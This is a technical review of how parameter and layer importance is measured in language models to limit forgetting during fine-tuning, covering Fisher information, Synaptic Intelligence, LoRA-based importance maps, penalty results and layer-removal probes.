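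Optimisation researchers have objected for years to using the empirical Fisher in place of the true Fisher. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls the empirical version considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice.

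Van de Ven (*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, 2025) tested how much the choice affects forgetting by training a small image classifier on five two-class tasks in a row. Each figure is an average over 30 runs with the best $\lambda$ for that version.

| Fisher used for protection | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, every class, all old data | 84.9% | 972 s |
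| Exact, every class, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One class drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical, gradients combined in batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No protection | 69.5% | 627 s |

Van de Ven recommends the exact version, with fewer examples if computing time is short. The evidence for preferring it is moderate, since the exact and empirical versions differ by 1.6 points and each average has a standard error of about 0.7. On an easier set of tasks, all versions reached about 99%. Every version was much better than no protection.

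The exact Fisher information is impractical to compute for a language model because it would require a backward pass for every possible next token at every position, and there may be more than 100,000 such tokens. The closest practical substitute is to sample one token from the model at each position, which requires an extra backward pass but keeps the estimate unbiased.

The batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, probably because code normally averages the gradients of a batch before squaring them, so opposite slopes cancel. This can change a map's ranking as well as its scale. Suppose two texts give one weight slopes of 3 and −3, and another weight slopes of 1 and 1. Squaring first gives the two weights average scores of 9 and 1, while averaging first gives them 0 and 1. Anyone publishing a Fisher map should therefore state the batch size and the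 source of the labels.

The time needed to compute the scores depends on the size of the probe. Song and colleagues report that computing a Fisher from 20,000 samples of the Pile, with labels drawn from the model, took 27.17 hours on one A800 GPU for GPT-J-6B and 25.97 hours for LLaMA-3.2-3B. The scores took up 22.65 GB and 11.97 GB respectively, about four bytes per weight.

### Synaptic Intelligence

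Fisher scores describe a model at one point, after training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead keep a running account during training. At each step, they multiply a weight's slope by its movement, which gives that weight's contribution to the change in loss. Added up over the run, this is

$$\omega_i = -\int_{t_0}^{t_1} g_i(t)\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt, \qquad \sum_i \omega_i = \mathcal{L}(t_0) - \mathcal{L}(t_1)$$

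The minus sign makes the credit positive when the loss falls. They then divide by the square of the net distance $\Delta_i$ that the weight moved:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. If a weight has moved so little that $\Delta_i^2$ is much smaller than $\xi$, as could easily happen in a short fine-tuning run, the division hardly corrects for distance.

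Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 6.5, and follows the slope downhill in infinitely small steps. The first weight moves from 0 to 1, which reduces the loss by 2. The second moves from 0 to 3, which reduces it by 4.5. Dividing these reductions by the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives final scores of 2 and 0.5 (with $\xi$ at zero). These scores are half the curvatures, so Synaptic Intelligence and the Fisher rank the weights in the same order. The undivided reductions equal the increases in loss from removing each weight, but only because training started from zero.

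| Score | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 1 | 3 | Distance from zero, whatever the loss |
| Weight times gradient | 0 | 0 | Cost of removal if the present slope continued |
| Exact removal | 2 | 4.5 | Loss added by setting the weight to zero |
| Fisher information | 4 | 1 | Sensitivity to a small move |
| Synaptic Intelligence before division | 2 | 4.5 | Share of the loss that training removed |
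| Synaptic Intelligence | 2 | 0.5 | That share per unit of squared distance |

Synaptic Intelligence needs no separate pass over the data, but it requires recording a few extra numbers for each weight during training, and few people who fine-tune a language model had access to its pretraining run. Song and colleagues therefore recorded these numbers during a further round of training on the Pile, using LoRA adapters. This took 1.15 hours for GPT-J and 1.19 hours for LLaMA, and the scores took up 3.5 GB and 1.3 GB respectively. Those sizes match four bytes for every query and value weight in these models, so the storage saving comes from covering fewer matrices.

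### Synaptic Intelligence with noisy gradients

The result for two weights assumes that every step uses the exact slope. In practice, each step uses a slope estimated from a small batch, and the score usually multiplies that estimate by a movement computed from the same estimate. Zenke and colleagues noted that noise in the estimates would typically make the scores too high. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) showed that this noise could account for most of the score.

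Suppose the true slope is 1 and the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability. With a learning rate of 1, the weight moves by 4 or −2. Multiplying the movement by the true slope gives an average credit of 1, but multiplying it by the noisy slope gives 16 or 4, an average of 10. The extra 9 is the variance of the noise, which is unrelated to how much the weight helped and does not shrink with longer training.

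In Benzing's experiments on small image classifiers, this bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased part. He separated the two by estimating the slope on a second, independent batch, then protected old tasks with three versions of the score. On a sequence of tasks from CIFAR, a set of small photographs, the ordinary version reached 74.4% accuracy. The unbiased version, which is closer to what Zenke and colleagues had intended, reached 72.5%. The version made only of the bias reached 75.1%, so the ordinary score protected old tasks mainly through its bias.

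Benzing's explanation lies in the optimiser. Adam keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's steps by $\sqrt{v}$. When noise dominates, each step adds roughly $(\text{noisy slope})^2/\sqrt{v}$ to the credit, and over a run the total becomes approximately proportional to

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{v}} = \sqrt{v}$$

Since $v$ is a rough estimate of the Fisher information, Synaptic Intelligence is close to the square root of the Fisher. Its measured correlation with $\sqrt{v}$ was almost 1 on handwritten digits and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task, but weaker on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty on moving the weights interfered. *Fishers for Free?* uses the same connection to replace the Fisher with Adam's running average, which takes almost no extra computation.

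If the same holds in language models, a Synaptic Intelligence map and a Fisher map would be two versions of one measurement, so their agreement would not be independent evidence. The Synaptic Intelligence map would also depend on training settings unrelated to knowledge, such as batch size. When Benzing raised the batch size to 2,048, which reduces the noise, CIFAR accuracy with Synaptic Intelligence fell from 74.4% to 70.0%, while accuracy with a score based directly on squared gradients stayed at 74.4%.

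### From weights to matrices and layers

Each cell of a map combines millions of weight scores into one number. The Qwen layer discussed earlier has 12.8 million query weights and 1.8 million value weights. In a hypothetical example, every query weight in that layer scores 1 and every value weight scores 3.

| Summary | Query matrix | Value matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12.8 million | 5.5 million |
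| Mean | 1 | 3 |
| L2 norm | 3,584 | 4,064 |
| Share of the top-scoring 10% of weights | 0% | 100% |

The query matrix ranks first by sum, and the value matrix ranks first by the other three summaries. With Fisher scores, the sum is proportional to the estimated damage from moving every weight in the matrix by the same small random amount. The mean gives the damage per weight, which is more useful when only a fixed number of weights can be frozen.

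The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, lies between the two. It gives the highest scores extra influence and still grows with matrix size. Song and colleagues used it for their map. Neither of their models has more value weights than query weights, so size alone cannot explain why the value matrices stood out.

The share of top-ranked weights in each layer or matrix depends only on the highest scores. In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) ranked the weights of Llama3-8B and found most of the top 0.1% in the value and output matrices of attention and in the up and down matrices of the MLP. When they scored weights with the empirical Fisher, the top 0.1% included weights from both lower and higher layers. A second score, the average gradient divided by the root of the average squared gradient, favoured the higher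 layers. Both scores used data from the new tasks, so they show which weights those tasks depend on or push most consistently in one direction. Low scores in the middle layers are therefore weak evidence for the team's suggestion that core pretraining knowledge lies there.

When signed scores are added, positive and negative values cancel. If two weights have $g_i w_i$ of 5 and −5, these products add up to zero, whereas their squares add up to 50. Molchanov and colleagues found that squaring the sum for a large group of weights gave very low correlation with the group's true importance, so they squared each weight's product before adding. That total still does not show how much the loss would rise if the whole group were removed, because weights can compensate for one another or fail together. Removing a whole layer and measuring the loss avoids this problem, and a model has few enough layers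 to make this practical.

### Logarithmic colour scales

Scores often vary so much between matrices that a linear colour scale would show one dark cell in a pale grid. Song and colleagues therefore took the logarithm of the norms before drawing their heatmap. Equal steps in colour then represent equal ratios between scores. Scores of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 would appear as evenly spaced shades, although the first makes up 90% of the total. A reader could think the second score is close to the first when it is only a tenth as high.

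The scale also exaggerates differences among tiny scores. A change from 0.001 to 0.01 looks as large as one from 100 to 1,000, even if both small values are noise. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so whoever draws the map has to drop those scores, take absolute values or add a constant, and each choice changes the picture. Readers can check whether a striking band of colour is a large effect if each cell also shows its original score or its share of the total.

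## Recording importance while training LoRA adapters

Synaptic Intelligence measures a weight's importance by multiplying its slope by its movement at each training step and adding up the results. LoRA freezes the original weights, so they do not move, and training software normally does not compute their slopes. *How to Complete Domain Tuning while Keeping General Ability in LLM* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, treats the adapter's product $BA$ as movement of the frozen matrix. The method records importance while adapters train on general text, then uses the scores to hold important weights in place during domain tuning.

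In the resulting map, the value matrices of the first four layers and the last layer stand out. The meaning of its scores depends heavily on a constant whose value the team does not report.

### A Fisher penalty for LoRA

The method's main rival is EWC-LoRA, which Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, developed to teach language models about household tasks without spoiling their general ability. Ordinary elastic weight consolidation keeps the original weights, the tuned weights and the Fisher scores in memory, which takes three times the space of the model. With LoRA, the difference between tuned and original weights is simply $BA$, so the penalty becomes

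$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\, h_i^2$$

where $h_i$ is an entry of $BA$. The scores $F_i$ come from the Pile, and the team computed them once, on the pretrained model. The published formula squares the slope of the loss on real text, which makes it the empirical Fisher.

Household training raised GPT-J's perplexity on 5,000 samples from the Pile from 3.443 to 3.675 with plain LoRA, but only to 3.537 with the penalty, a rise about 60% smaller. The model learned just as well with the penalty, scoring 67.0% on a counting test, against 63.9% with plain LoRA, and writing plans equally well.

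Xiang and colleagues also tested the Fisher penalty and LoRA separately in a smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B. Perplexity started at 4.120 and rose to 4.995 with the Fisher penalty on full fine-tuning, 4.360 with LoRA alone and 4.193 with both. LoRA alone therefore protected this model better than the Fisher penalty alone. The team did not test a penalty that treated all weights equally, so it is unclear how much the Fisher scores helped beyond the effect of keeping all weights close to their original values.

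Computing the scores only once may be a weakness when a model learns many tasks in a row. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught an image classifier 100 classes in ten batches. Final accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 83.9% with scores computed in advance and 87.9% with scores updated after each batch. The gain from updating more likely comes from when they computed the scores and on which data than from their suggested explanation, that scores computed in advance pick up noise from the frozen weights. Their own proof shows that the slope with respect to a tuned matrix equals the slope with respect to its update. The experiment is also a loose test of the household method, because the advance scores came from the classes the model was about to learn, not from a general corpus. Someone planning a single round of medical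 tuning has no earlier rounds to update the scores for.

### Training on the Pile, then on a domain

Song and colleagues first add rank-8 adapters to GPT-J-6B or LLaMA-3.2-3B and train them on the Pile for five epochs (passes through the data), recording importance during training. They then tune the model for five epochs on SciQ (a set of science questions), PiQA or MedMCQA. Both stages use a learning rate of 0.0008 and a batch size of 20.

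The recording ends before the model receives any domain questions, so the importance map is based on general text and could be used for all three domains.

However, the recording starts after pretraining, so it doesn't show how the model acquired its general knowledge. A model that assigned equal probability to each of LLaMA's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. Pretraining had already lowered that by about 10, to 1.60 (a perplexity of 4.94). The lowest perplexity the team reports for LLaMA is 4.64. If training on the Pile produced all of that improvement, it lowered the loss by another 0.06, or 0.6% of the reduction from pretraining. The adapters could find important directions in such a short run, but their credits cover only this small adjustment.

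During domain tuning, the team minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} + \varphi \sum_l s_l \sum_{i \in l} \Omega_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{Pile}}\big)^2$$

where $\Omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, $s_l$ is an extra weighting for layer $l$, and $\varphi$ sets the overall strength. The penalty measures distance from the weights at the end of the Pile stage, whereas the household method measures distance from the original model.

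### A stand-in for the gradient

LoRA training computes slopes for $A$ and $B$ but not for the large matrix beside them. *LoRA-Pro* (2024) shows that LoRA is equivalent to training the large matrix with a "virtual" low-rank gradient, and Song and colleagues use this as a stand-in for the missing slope. Write $g^A$ and $g^B$ for the slopes of $A$ and $B$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent changes the product by

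$$\Delta W_t = B_{t+1}A_{t+1} - B_tA_t = -\eta\,\underbrace{\big(g^B A_t + B_t g^A - \eta\, g^B g^A\big)}_{\tilde g_t}$$

The bracket $\tilde g_t$ is the stand-in gradient. By construction, it is the adapter's own step divided by the learning rate, with the sign reversed. Multiplying it by the step therefore just squares the step:

$$\omega_i = -\sum_t \tilde g_{i,t}\,\Delta w_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_t (\Delta w_{i,t})^2$$

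In ordinary Synaptic Intelligence under plain gradient descent, the credit for each weight is also a sum of squared steps, as the analysis by Zenke and colleagues implies, but each step is proportional to the weight's true gradient. This proportionality does not hold in LoRA, so *LoRA-Pro* adjusts the updates of $A$ and $B$ to bring the virtual gradient closer to the true one.

The stand-in gradient can give more credit to a weight whose movement raised the loss than to one whose movement lowered it, as a rank-1 adapter on two weights shows. Let $A$ be (1, 2) and $B$ be zero, as at the start of training, with true slopes of 3 and −1 for the two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. The slope for $B$ is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, so $B$ moves to −0.1, and the two weights move by −0.1 and −0.2. According to the true slopes, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2.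 The stand-in gradient gives the weights credits of 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5 although the loss fell by only 0.1.

At the start of training, $B$ is zero and $A$ is random, so each entry of the stand-in gradient is a random mixture of the true slopes in its row. A row of a query matrix in LLaMA-3.2-3B has 3,072 weights. At rank 8, if their slopes are similar in size, a weight's own slope accounts for only about 0.3% of the expected square of its entry. The ranking of weights within a row is therefore mostly random at first.

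The blurring affects totals over a whole matrix much less, because a matrix with larger true gradients still tends to get a larger stand-in gradient. It is therefore a bigger problem for a penalty on individual weights than for a heatmap of whole matrices.

Recording importance on $A$ and $B$ separately would not have avoided the problem. The model's output depends only on the product of these two thin matrices, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues prove that separate penalties do not account for how the matrices act together. In the image experiment, separate scores gave a final accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 87.9% for scores on the full-sized update.

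### Step size or wandering

The final score divides the credit by the squared net movement plus the constant $\xi$:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\sum_t (\Delta w_{i,t})^2}{\big(\sum_t \Delta w_{i,t}\big)^2 + \xi}$$

Suppose first that $\xi$ is negligible. If a weight takes $T$ steps with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score becomes

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{\eta T}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m^2}\right)$$

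A weight that drifts steadily has no variance and scores $1/(\eta T)$, whatever its gradient. With the team's learning rate of 0.0008 and 1,000 training steps, the score is 1/(0.0008 × 1,000) = 1.25. Steps of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ give the same score because the step size cancels.

A weight that steps in random directions typically ends up only $\sqrt{T}$ step lengths from where it started, so it scores about $1/\eta$, or 1,250. Such a score could be a sign of importance, because a weight at the bottom of a steep valley in the loss gets pushed back whenever it leaves, so its steps largely cancel. But random differences between batches produce the same back-and-forth movement in a flat valley.

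If $\xi$ is much larger than the squared net movement, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, and

$$\Omega_i \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\xi}\sum_t (\Delta w_{i,t})^2 = \frac{\eta}{\xi}\sum_t \tilde g_{i,t}^{\,2}$$

This is a sum of squared proxy gradients, in effect an empirical Fisher computed on batches and made less precise by the adapter. It now depends heavily on the step size and hardly at all on how much the weights wander during training.

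| Path over 1,000 steps | Score with $\xi$ negligible | Score with $\xi$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady steps of $10^{-5}$ | 1.25 | 0.114 |
| Steady steps of $10^{-6}$ | 1.25 | 0.00125 |
| Random steps of $10^{-5}$, typical result | 1,250 | 0.125 |
| Random steps of $10^{-6}$, typical result | 1,250 | 0.00125 |

When $\xi$ is 0.001, the two steady weights differ by a factor of about 91. Zenke and colleagues used 0.001 in one experiment and 0.1 in another, on networks they trained from scratch. Adapters tend to change each original weight very little, so $\xi$ may well have been the larger term in the denominator in Song and colleagues' runs. If so, the map is essentially a Fisher map of the adapters.

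A tiny $\xi$ would also make the heatmap sensitive to chance. Of the weights that move randomly for 1,000 steps, roughly one in forty ends within a single step length of its starting point. Each of these weights would score at least 1.25 million, a thousand times the typical score. The L2 norm of the matrix would then come almost entirely from weights that happened to end near where they started.

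All of this assumes plain gradient descent, as the published derivation does. Song and colleagues don't name their optimiser, but they may have used AdamW, a variant of Adam, since Xiang and colleagues did so with the same rank, LoRA scaling constant and batch size. Adam's rescaling removes much of the information about slopes from the step sizes of $A$ and $B$. If the code computes the stand-in gradient from the raw slopes and multiplies it by the actual movement, the product is no longer a square and can be negative. Song and colleagues say they will release their code, where anyone reusing the map can check the optimiser and the value of $\xi$.

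### Two rows of a heatmap

The published heatmap has one row for query matrices and one for value matrices, and each cell shows the logarithm of a matrix's L2 norm. The value matrices have higher norms overall, especially in the first four layers and the last one. The query matrices have relatively low norms in every layer.

Neither the caption nor the accompanying text names the model. Both candidates, GPT-J and LLaMA-3.2-3B, have 28 layers, so counting the cells would not identify it. A value matrix with a higher norm than the query matrix would be more surprising in LLaMA. In GPT-J the two matrices are the same size, but in LLaMA 24 query heads share 8 value heads, so a value matrix has a third as many weights. If every weight had the same score, LLaMA's query matrix would have a norm about 1.7 times as high. Sharing may explain part of the pattern, because each value head in LLaMA serves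 three query heads.

Key, output and feed-forward matrices do not appear in the heatmap, almost certainly because they had no adapters. Adapting only queries and values is a common default. Sebastian Raschka's *where to insert lora adapters* traces it to the original LoRA experiments on GPT-3, which used only two datasets. In those experiments, adapting queries and values together worked better than adapting queries or keys alone with the same number of parameters. The heatmap covers about an eighth of the weights in a LLaMA layer and a sixth of those in a GPT-J layer, so it supports only a comparison of values with queries.

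The pattern has explanations that have little to do with stored knowledge. Changing a value matrix directly alters what attention copies, while changing a query matrix acts only through the attention weights and has little effect where a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Changes to the first layers affect every later layer. This does not explain the last layer, but changes there most directly affect which words the model predicts, and training on the Pile may have made such changes by fitting the model to the Pile's mix of web pages, code and academic text.

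### Layer weights from a softmax

Song and colleagues use the norms a second time, to decide how strongly the penalty should protect each layer. They pass the layers' norms through a softmax:

$$s_l = \frac{\exp(\lVert\Omega_l\rVert_2)}{\sum_k \exp(\lVert\Omega_k\rVert_2)}$$

The ratio between two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their inputs, and it grows exponentially with that difference. Suppose a model has three layers with norms of 12, 10 and 8. Their softmax weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the first layer gets 54 times the weight of the third, although its norm is only 1.5 times as large.

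The result also depends on the scale of the norms. Dividing all three by ten changes the weights to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, while multiplying them by ten gives the first layer nearly all the weight. This scale depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and $\xi$, so it carries no information about general knowledge.

If $\xi$ were negligible, the softmax would concentrate almost entirely on one layer. No weight could score less than $1/(\eta T)$, which is 1.25 in the example with 1,000 steps. A LLaMA layer has about 12.6 million query and value weights, so its norm would be at least 1.25 × √12,600,000, or about 4,400. If one layer's norm were 1% lower than another's, the difference would be 44, and the lower layer would get $e^{-44}$ times the other's softmax weight. Protecting a single layer is hard to reconcile with how well the penalty worked, so either $\xi$ was large enough to keep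 the norms small or the code rescales them before the softmax.

The heatmap shows the logarithms of the norms, but the published softmax uses the norms themselves, so two layers with similar colours could receive very different protection.

### Forgetting and accuracy after domain tuning

The team compared its method with plain LoRA, the same two-stage training without a penalty, and the Fisher penalty. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.2-3B, with perplexity measured on the Pile after training on the dataset named in the column.

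| Method | SciQ: perplexity | SciQ: accuracy | PiQA: perplexity | PiQA: accuracy | MedMCQA: perplexity | MedMCQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.94 | 95.10% | 4.94 | 48.53% | 4.94 | 18.50% |
| Plain LoRA | 5.05 | 96.20% | 5.43 | 48.75% | 5.04 | 53.69% |
| Pile stage, then no penalty | 5.31 | 96.10% | 5.58 | 46.91% | 5.15 | 53.12% |
| Fisher penalty | 4.88 | 96.30% | 4.98 | 48.45% | 4.79 | 56.39% |
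| Song and colleagues, no layer weights | 4.75 | 96.80% | 4.96 | 49.70% | 4.74 | 54.41% |
| Song and colleagues, full method | 4.64 | 97.10% | 4.90 | 51.14% | 4.64 | 55.80% |

The full method has the lowest perplexity on the Pile in all three cases. Song and colleagues compared it with the Fisher penalty on LLaMA using t-tests, and found significant differences in perplexity on all three datasets and in accuracy on SciQ and PiQA. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the lower perplexity.

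The accuracy columns are less informative than they look. LLaMA already answered 95% of the SciQ questions correctly, so it had little room to improve. Each PiQA question has two options, and every PiQA score in the table is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team still used PiQA accuracy to choose $\varphi$, stopping at a value beyond which that accuracy would fall.

MedMCQA is the only dataset on which a model learned a good deal while being trained to avoid forgetting. Even there, the original model scored 18.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Some of the rise to above 50% must come from practice with the format. The full method led to less forgetting than the Fisher penalty but slightly lower accuracy.

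The GPT-J results give weaker support. The original model's perplexity was 3.28. After fine-tuning on SciQ, it was 3.43 with plain LoRA, 3.38 with the Fisher penalty and 3.35 with the full method. After fine-tuning on MedMCQA, perplexity was 3.34 with the full method and 3.49 with plain LoRA, but the protection lowered medical accuracy by about two points, from 38.4% to 36.1%. RSLoRA, a version of LoRA with a different scaling factor and no importance scores, was almost as accurate as the full method (35.7%) and had a lower perplexity (3.31).

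### The effect of the extra Pile training

LLaMA ended with a lower perplexity on the Pile than it had before any tuning. This improvement probably came from the first stage, which trained LLaMA on the Pile, because a penalty can keep a model from getting worse at general text but does not make it better. The GPT-J results support this explanation, since none of the methods brought GPT-J below its original perplexity. Its developers had already pretrained it on the Pile, so it had little to gain from more training on that text.

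This makes the original model a poor baseline for measuring forgetting. The right baseline is the model at the end of the Pile stage, but the team does not report its perplexity. If that perplexity were 4.50, for example, the SciQ run, which ended at 4.64, would have caused some forgetting, even though it looks like an improvement in the table.

The extra training cannot fully explain the result, because the unpenalised version also had it and ended at 5.31 after SciQ, worse than plain LoRA. The penalty evidently preserved something that tuning without it destroyed. Part of this was probably the recent adjustment to the Pile rather than knowledge from pretraining. Testing on something the Pile stage did not train on, such as a broad exam, would have helped to separate the two.

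The Fisher results are also puzzling. The penalty pulls the model toward its original weights, but LLaMA's perplexity ended below its original value after both SciQ and MedMCQA. When Xiang and colleagues applied the method to four models, perplexity rose slightly in all of them. Song and colleagues may have given the Fisher version the Pile stage too, though they do not say so. They also do not report the penalty strength $\lambda$ for this comparison, and a poorly chosen $\lambda$ could account for a difference of this size.

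### Contribution of the importance scores

Removing the layer weights raised LLaMA's perplexity after SciQ from 4.64 to 4.75, and removing the whole penalty raised it to 5.31. Most of the benefit therefore came from the penalty on individual weights, even though the stand-in gradient makes their importance scores less precise.

The smaller gain from layer weights is uncertain. On MedMCQA, the full method has a perplexity of 4.64 in the main results but 4.69 in the ablation, where the version without layer weights has 4.74. The 0.05 gain from layer weights is no larger than the difference between the full method's two reported perplexities. Removing the weights may also have changed the strength of the penalty. The softmax weights sum to 1, so if the simpler version gives each of the 28 layers a weight of 1, its total weighting is 28 times as large. The paper does not report which value replaced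 them.

In the team's own runs, the new method was much faster, taking about 1.2 hours to score LLaMA, compared with 26 for the Fisher. But the Fisher run took nearly five seconds per sample, and it need not be so slow. In the image experiments of Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, adding a Fisher penalty lengthened training from 10 minutes 22 seconds to 10 minutes 31 seconds per task. The saving in storage is even easier to match. In the household method's penalty, $h_i$ is zero for every matrix without an adapter, so those matrices' Fisher scores can be discarded. Fisher scores for the query and value matrices alone would take up no more space than the new method's scores.

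None of the comparisons tests whether the map identifies the right weights. Song and colleagues did not try a penalty with the same score for every weight, or one with the scores shuffled among weights and layers. Either could have reduced forgetting just by keeping the model close to a version that had just been trained on the Pile. If a uniform penalty of well-chosen strength also brought LLaMA to 4.64 after SciQ, the peaks in the first four layers and the last layer would not have contributed to the result.

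## Scoring layers by removing them

Gradient scores estimate what would happen if a weight disappeared. With whole layers, a researcher can remove each in turn and measure the result. The residual stream makes this easy, since skipping layer $l$ just means passing its input on unchanged:

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)}$$

The other layers run as usual, and the layer's score is the rise in loss on a general probe $D$:

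$$I^{(l)} = \mathcal{L}_D(\text{model without layer } l) - \mathcal{L}_D(\text{full model})$$

Scoring a 28-layer model takes 29 passes over the probe, one with every layer in place as the baseline and one with each layer removed. None of the passes requires gradients. A score of 0.5 means removing the layer multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A negative score means the model does better on the probe without the layer.

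Skipping a layer is a harsh test because the next layer receives a kind of vector it didn't receive in training. Skipping also removes whatever the layer adds regardless of the text, which later layers may treat as a constant. Replacing the layer's output with its average over the probe would keep that constant and remove only the part that varies with the text.

### ADEPT's layer probe

Zhang and colleagues used this procedure to get the layer scores in ADEPT's map, testing every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B and of LLaMA3-8B on their 580 exam questions. In all four models, the early layers scored highest, and scores generally fell with depth. The Qwen models had most of their importance in the first ten layers, though the peak was slightly less sharp in the larger versions. LLaMA3-8B had a broader spread, with noticeable scores in the middle and upper layers.

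The end of the model does not quite follow this trend. The second-to-last layer scored higher than its neighbours in all four models. The team's choice of the four least important layers in each model is informative about the last layer. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Last layer | Four least important layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 22, 23, 25, 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 28, 30, 31, 35 |
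| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 26, 28, 29, 30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 31 | 22, 23, 24, 28 |

The last layer is among the four lowest-scoring layers in the two smaller models, and it scores lowest in Qwen3-1.7B. It is not among the lowest four in the two 8B models. ADEPT's probe therefore matches the LoRA-based heatmap in the first layers but gives little support to the heatmap's second peak, at the last layer.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the team also used three gradient-based methods, each to choose the four least important layers. Summing weight times gradient over each layer gave layers 23, 24, 25 and 27, combining the ranks of each layer's parts gave 22, 24, 25 and 27, and Fisher information gave 23 to 26. Including the selection made by removal, any two of the four selections share two or three layers, whereas two random selections would share about 0.6 on average. Gradients and removal therefore seem to agree on the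 region that matters least for these questions. Of the last two layers, the Fisher selection includes only layer 26, while the other three include only layer 27. The comparison covers only the least important layers, so we can't tell from it whether the methods agree on the most important one.

### Block Influence and the removal of blocks

Much of the early work on removing layers, in 2024, aimed to make models smaller. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a score called Block Influence, which needs only one pass over unlabelled text for all layers together. It measures how much a layer turns the vectors in the residual stream:

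$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r^{(l-1)} \cdot r^{(l)}}{\lVert r^{(l-1)}\rVert\,\lVert r^{(l)}\rVert}\right]$$

The average runs over tokens. A layer that leaves every vector pointing the same way scores zero.

The score depends heavily on the incoming vector's length. If a layer adds (0, 1) to the vector (1, 0), the vector turns by 45 degrees and the layer scores 0.293. If the incoming vector is (10, 0), the same addition scores 0.005. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained model the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each layer's addition stays about the same size. Later layers therefore turn the stream less even if they contribute just as much. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a related account, the "Curse of Depth", in which the common practice of normalising each layer's input pushes deep layers towards passing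 their input through unchanged.

Even so, Block Influence was a useful guide to which layers could be removed. Men and colleagues deleted the nine lowest-scoring of Llama2-7B's 32 layers (layers 21 to 29), and accuracy on MMLU fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%. However, the model's score for summarizing news articles in one sentence fell from 19.40 to 0.67. In a version of the model with its weights stored at lower precision, deleting nine layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78 but left MMLU accuracy at 43%. MMLU alone would therefore have understated how much the deleted layers contributed.

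Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed still larger blocks. To remove $n$ consecutive layers, they looked for the starting point at which the stream turned least over the whole block, using the angle

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(l)} \cdot x^{(l+n)}}{\lVert x^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(l+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

between the last token's vector on entering the block and on leaving it. They then deleted the block and, in most of their comparisons, repaired some of the damage by training LoRA adapters briefly on web text. The smallest angles were usually in the deeper part of the model. Blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest, so the team advises against ever deleting it.

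MMLU accuracy stayed nearly level as the removed blocks grew, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing about 20% of the layers in Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45–55% in Llama-2 models. The loss on web text, measured after the repair training, instead rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed. Scores on tests of mathematics (GSM8K) and of choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) fell with any removal.

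Gromov and colleagues infer that the shallow layers probably play a critical part in storing knowledge. This is partly sound, because if a model still answers MMLU questions without half its layers, the remaining half must hold the knowledge those answers need. But the deleted half could have held a second copy of that knowledge.

### Two layers that cover for each other

Backups of this kind are a serious problem for single-layer scores. For example, a model choosing between two answers has a loss of $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one in logits. Two layers each add 4 to this lead.

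| Layers present | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Either one alone | 4 | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.693 |

Removing either layer alone raises the loss by about 0.018, so each looks unimportant. Removing both layers raises the loss by 0.693, nearly twenty times the sum of their individual scores.

Suppose instead that the second layer needs the first layer's output, so that the lead is 8 with both layers and 0 with either one alone. Removing either layer raises the loss by 0.693, and the two scores add up to twice the damage of removing both. Single removals understate the importance of layers that can substitute for each other, and they count the same damage repeatedly when layers form a chain. Early layers start the longest chains, so this repeated counting favours them.

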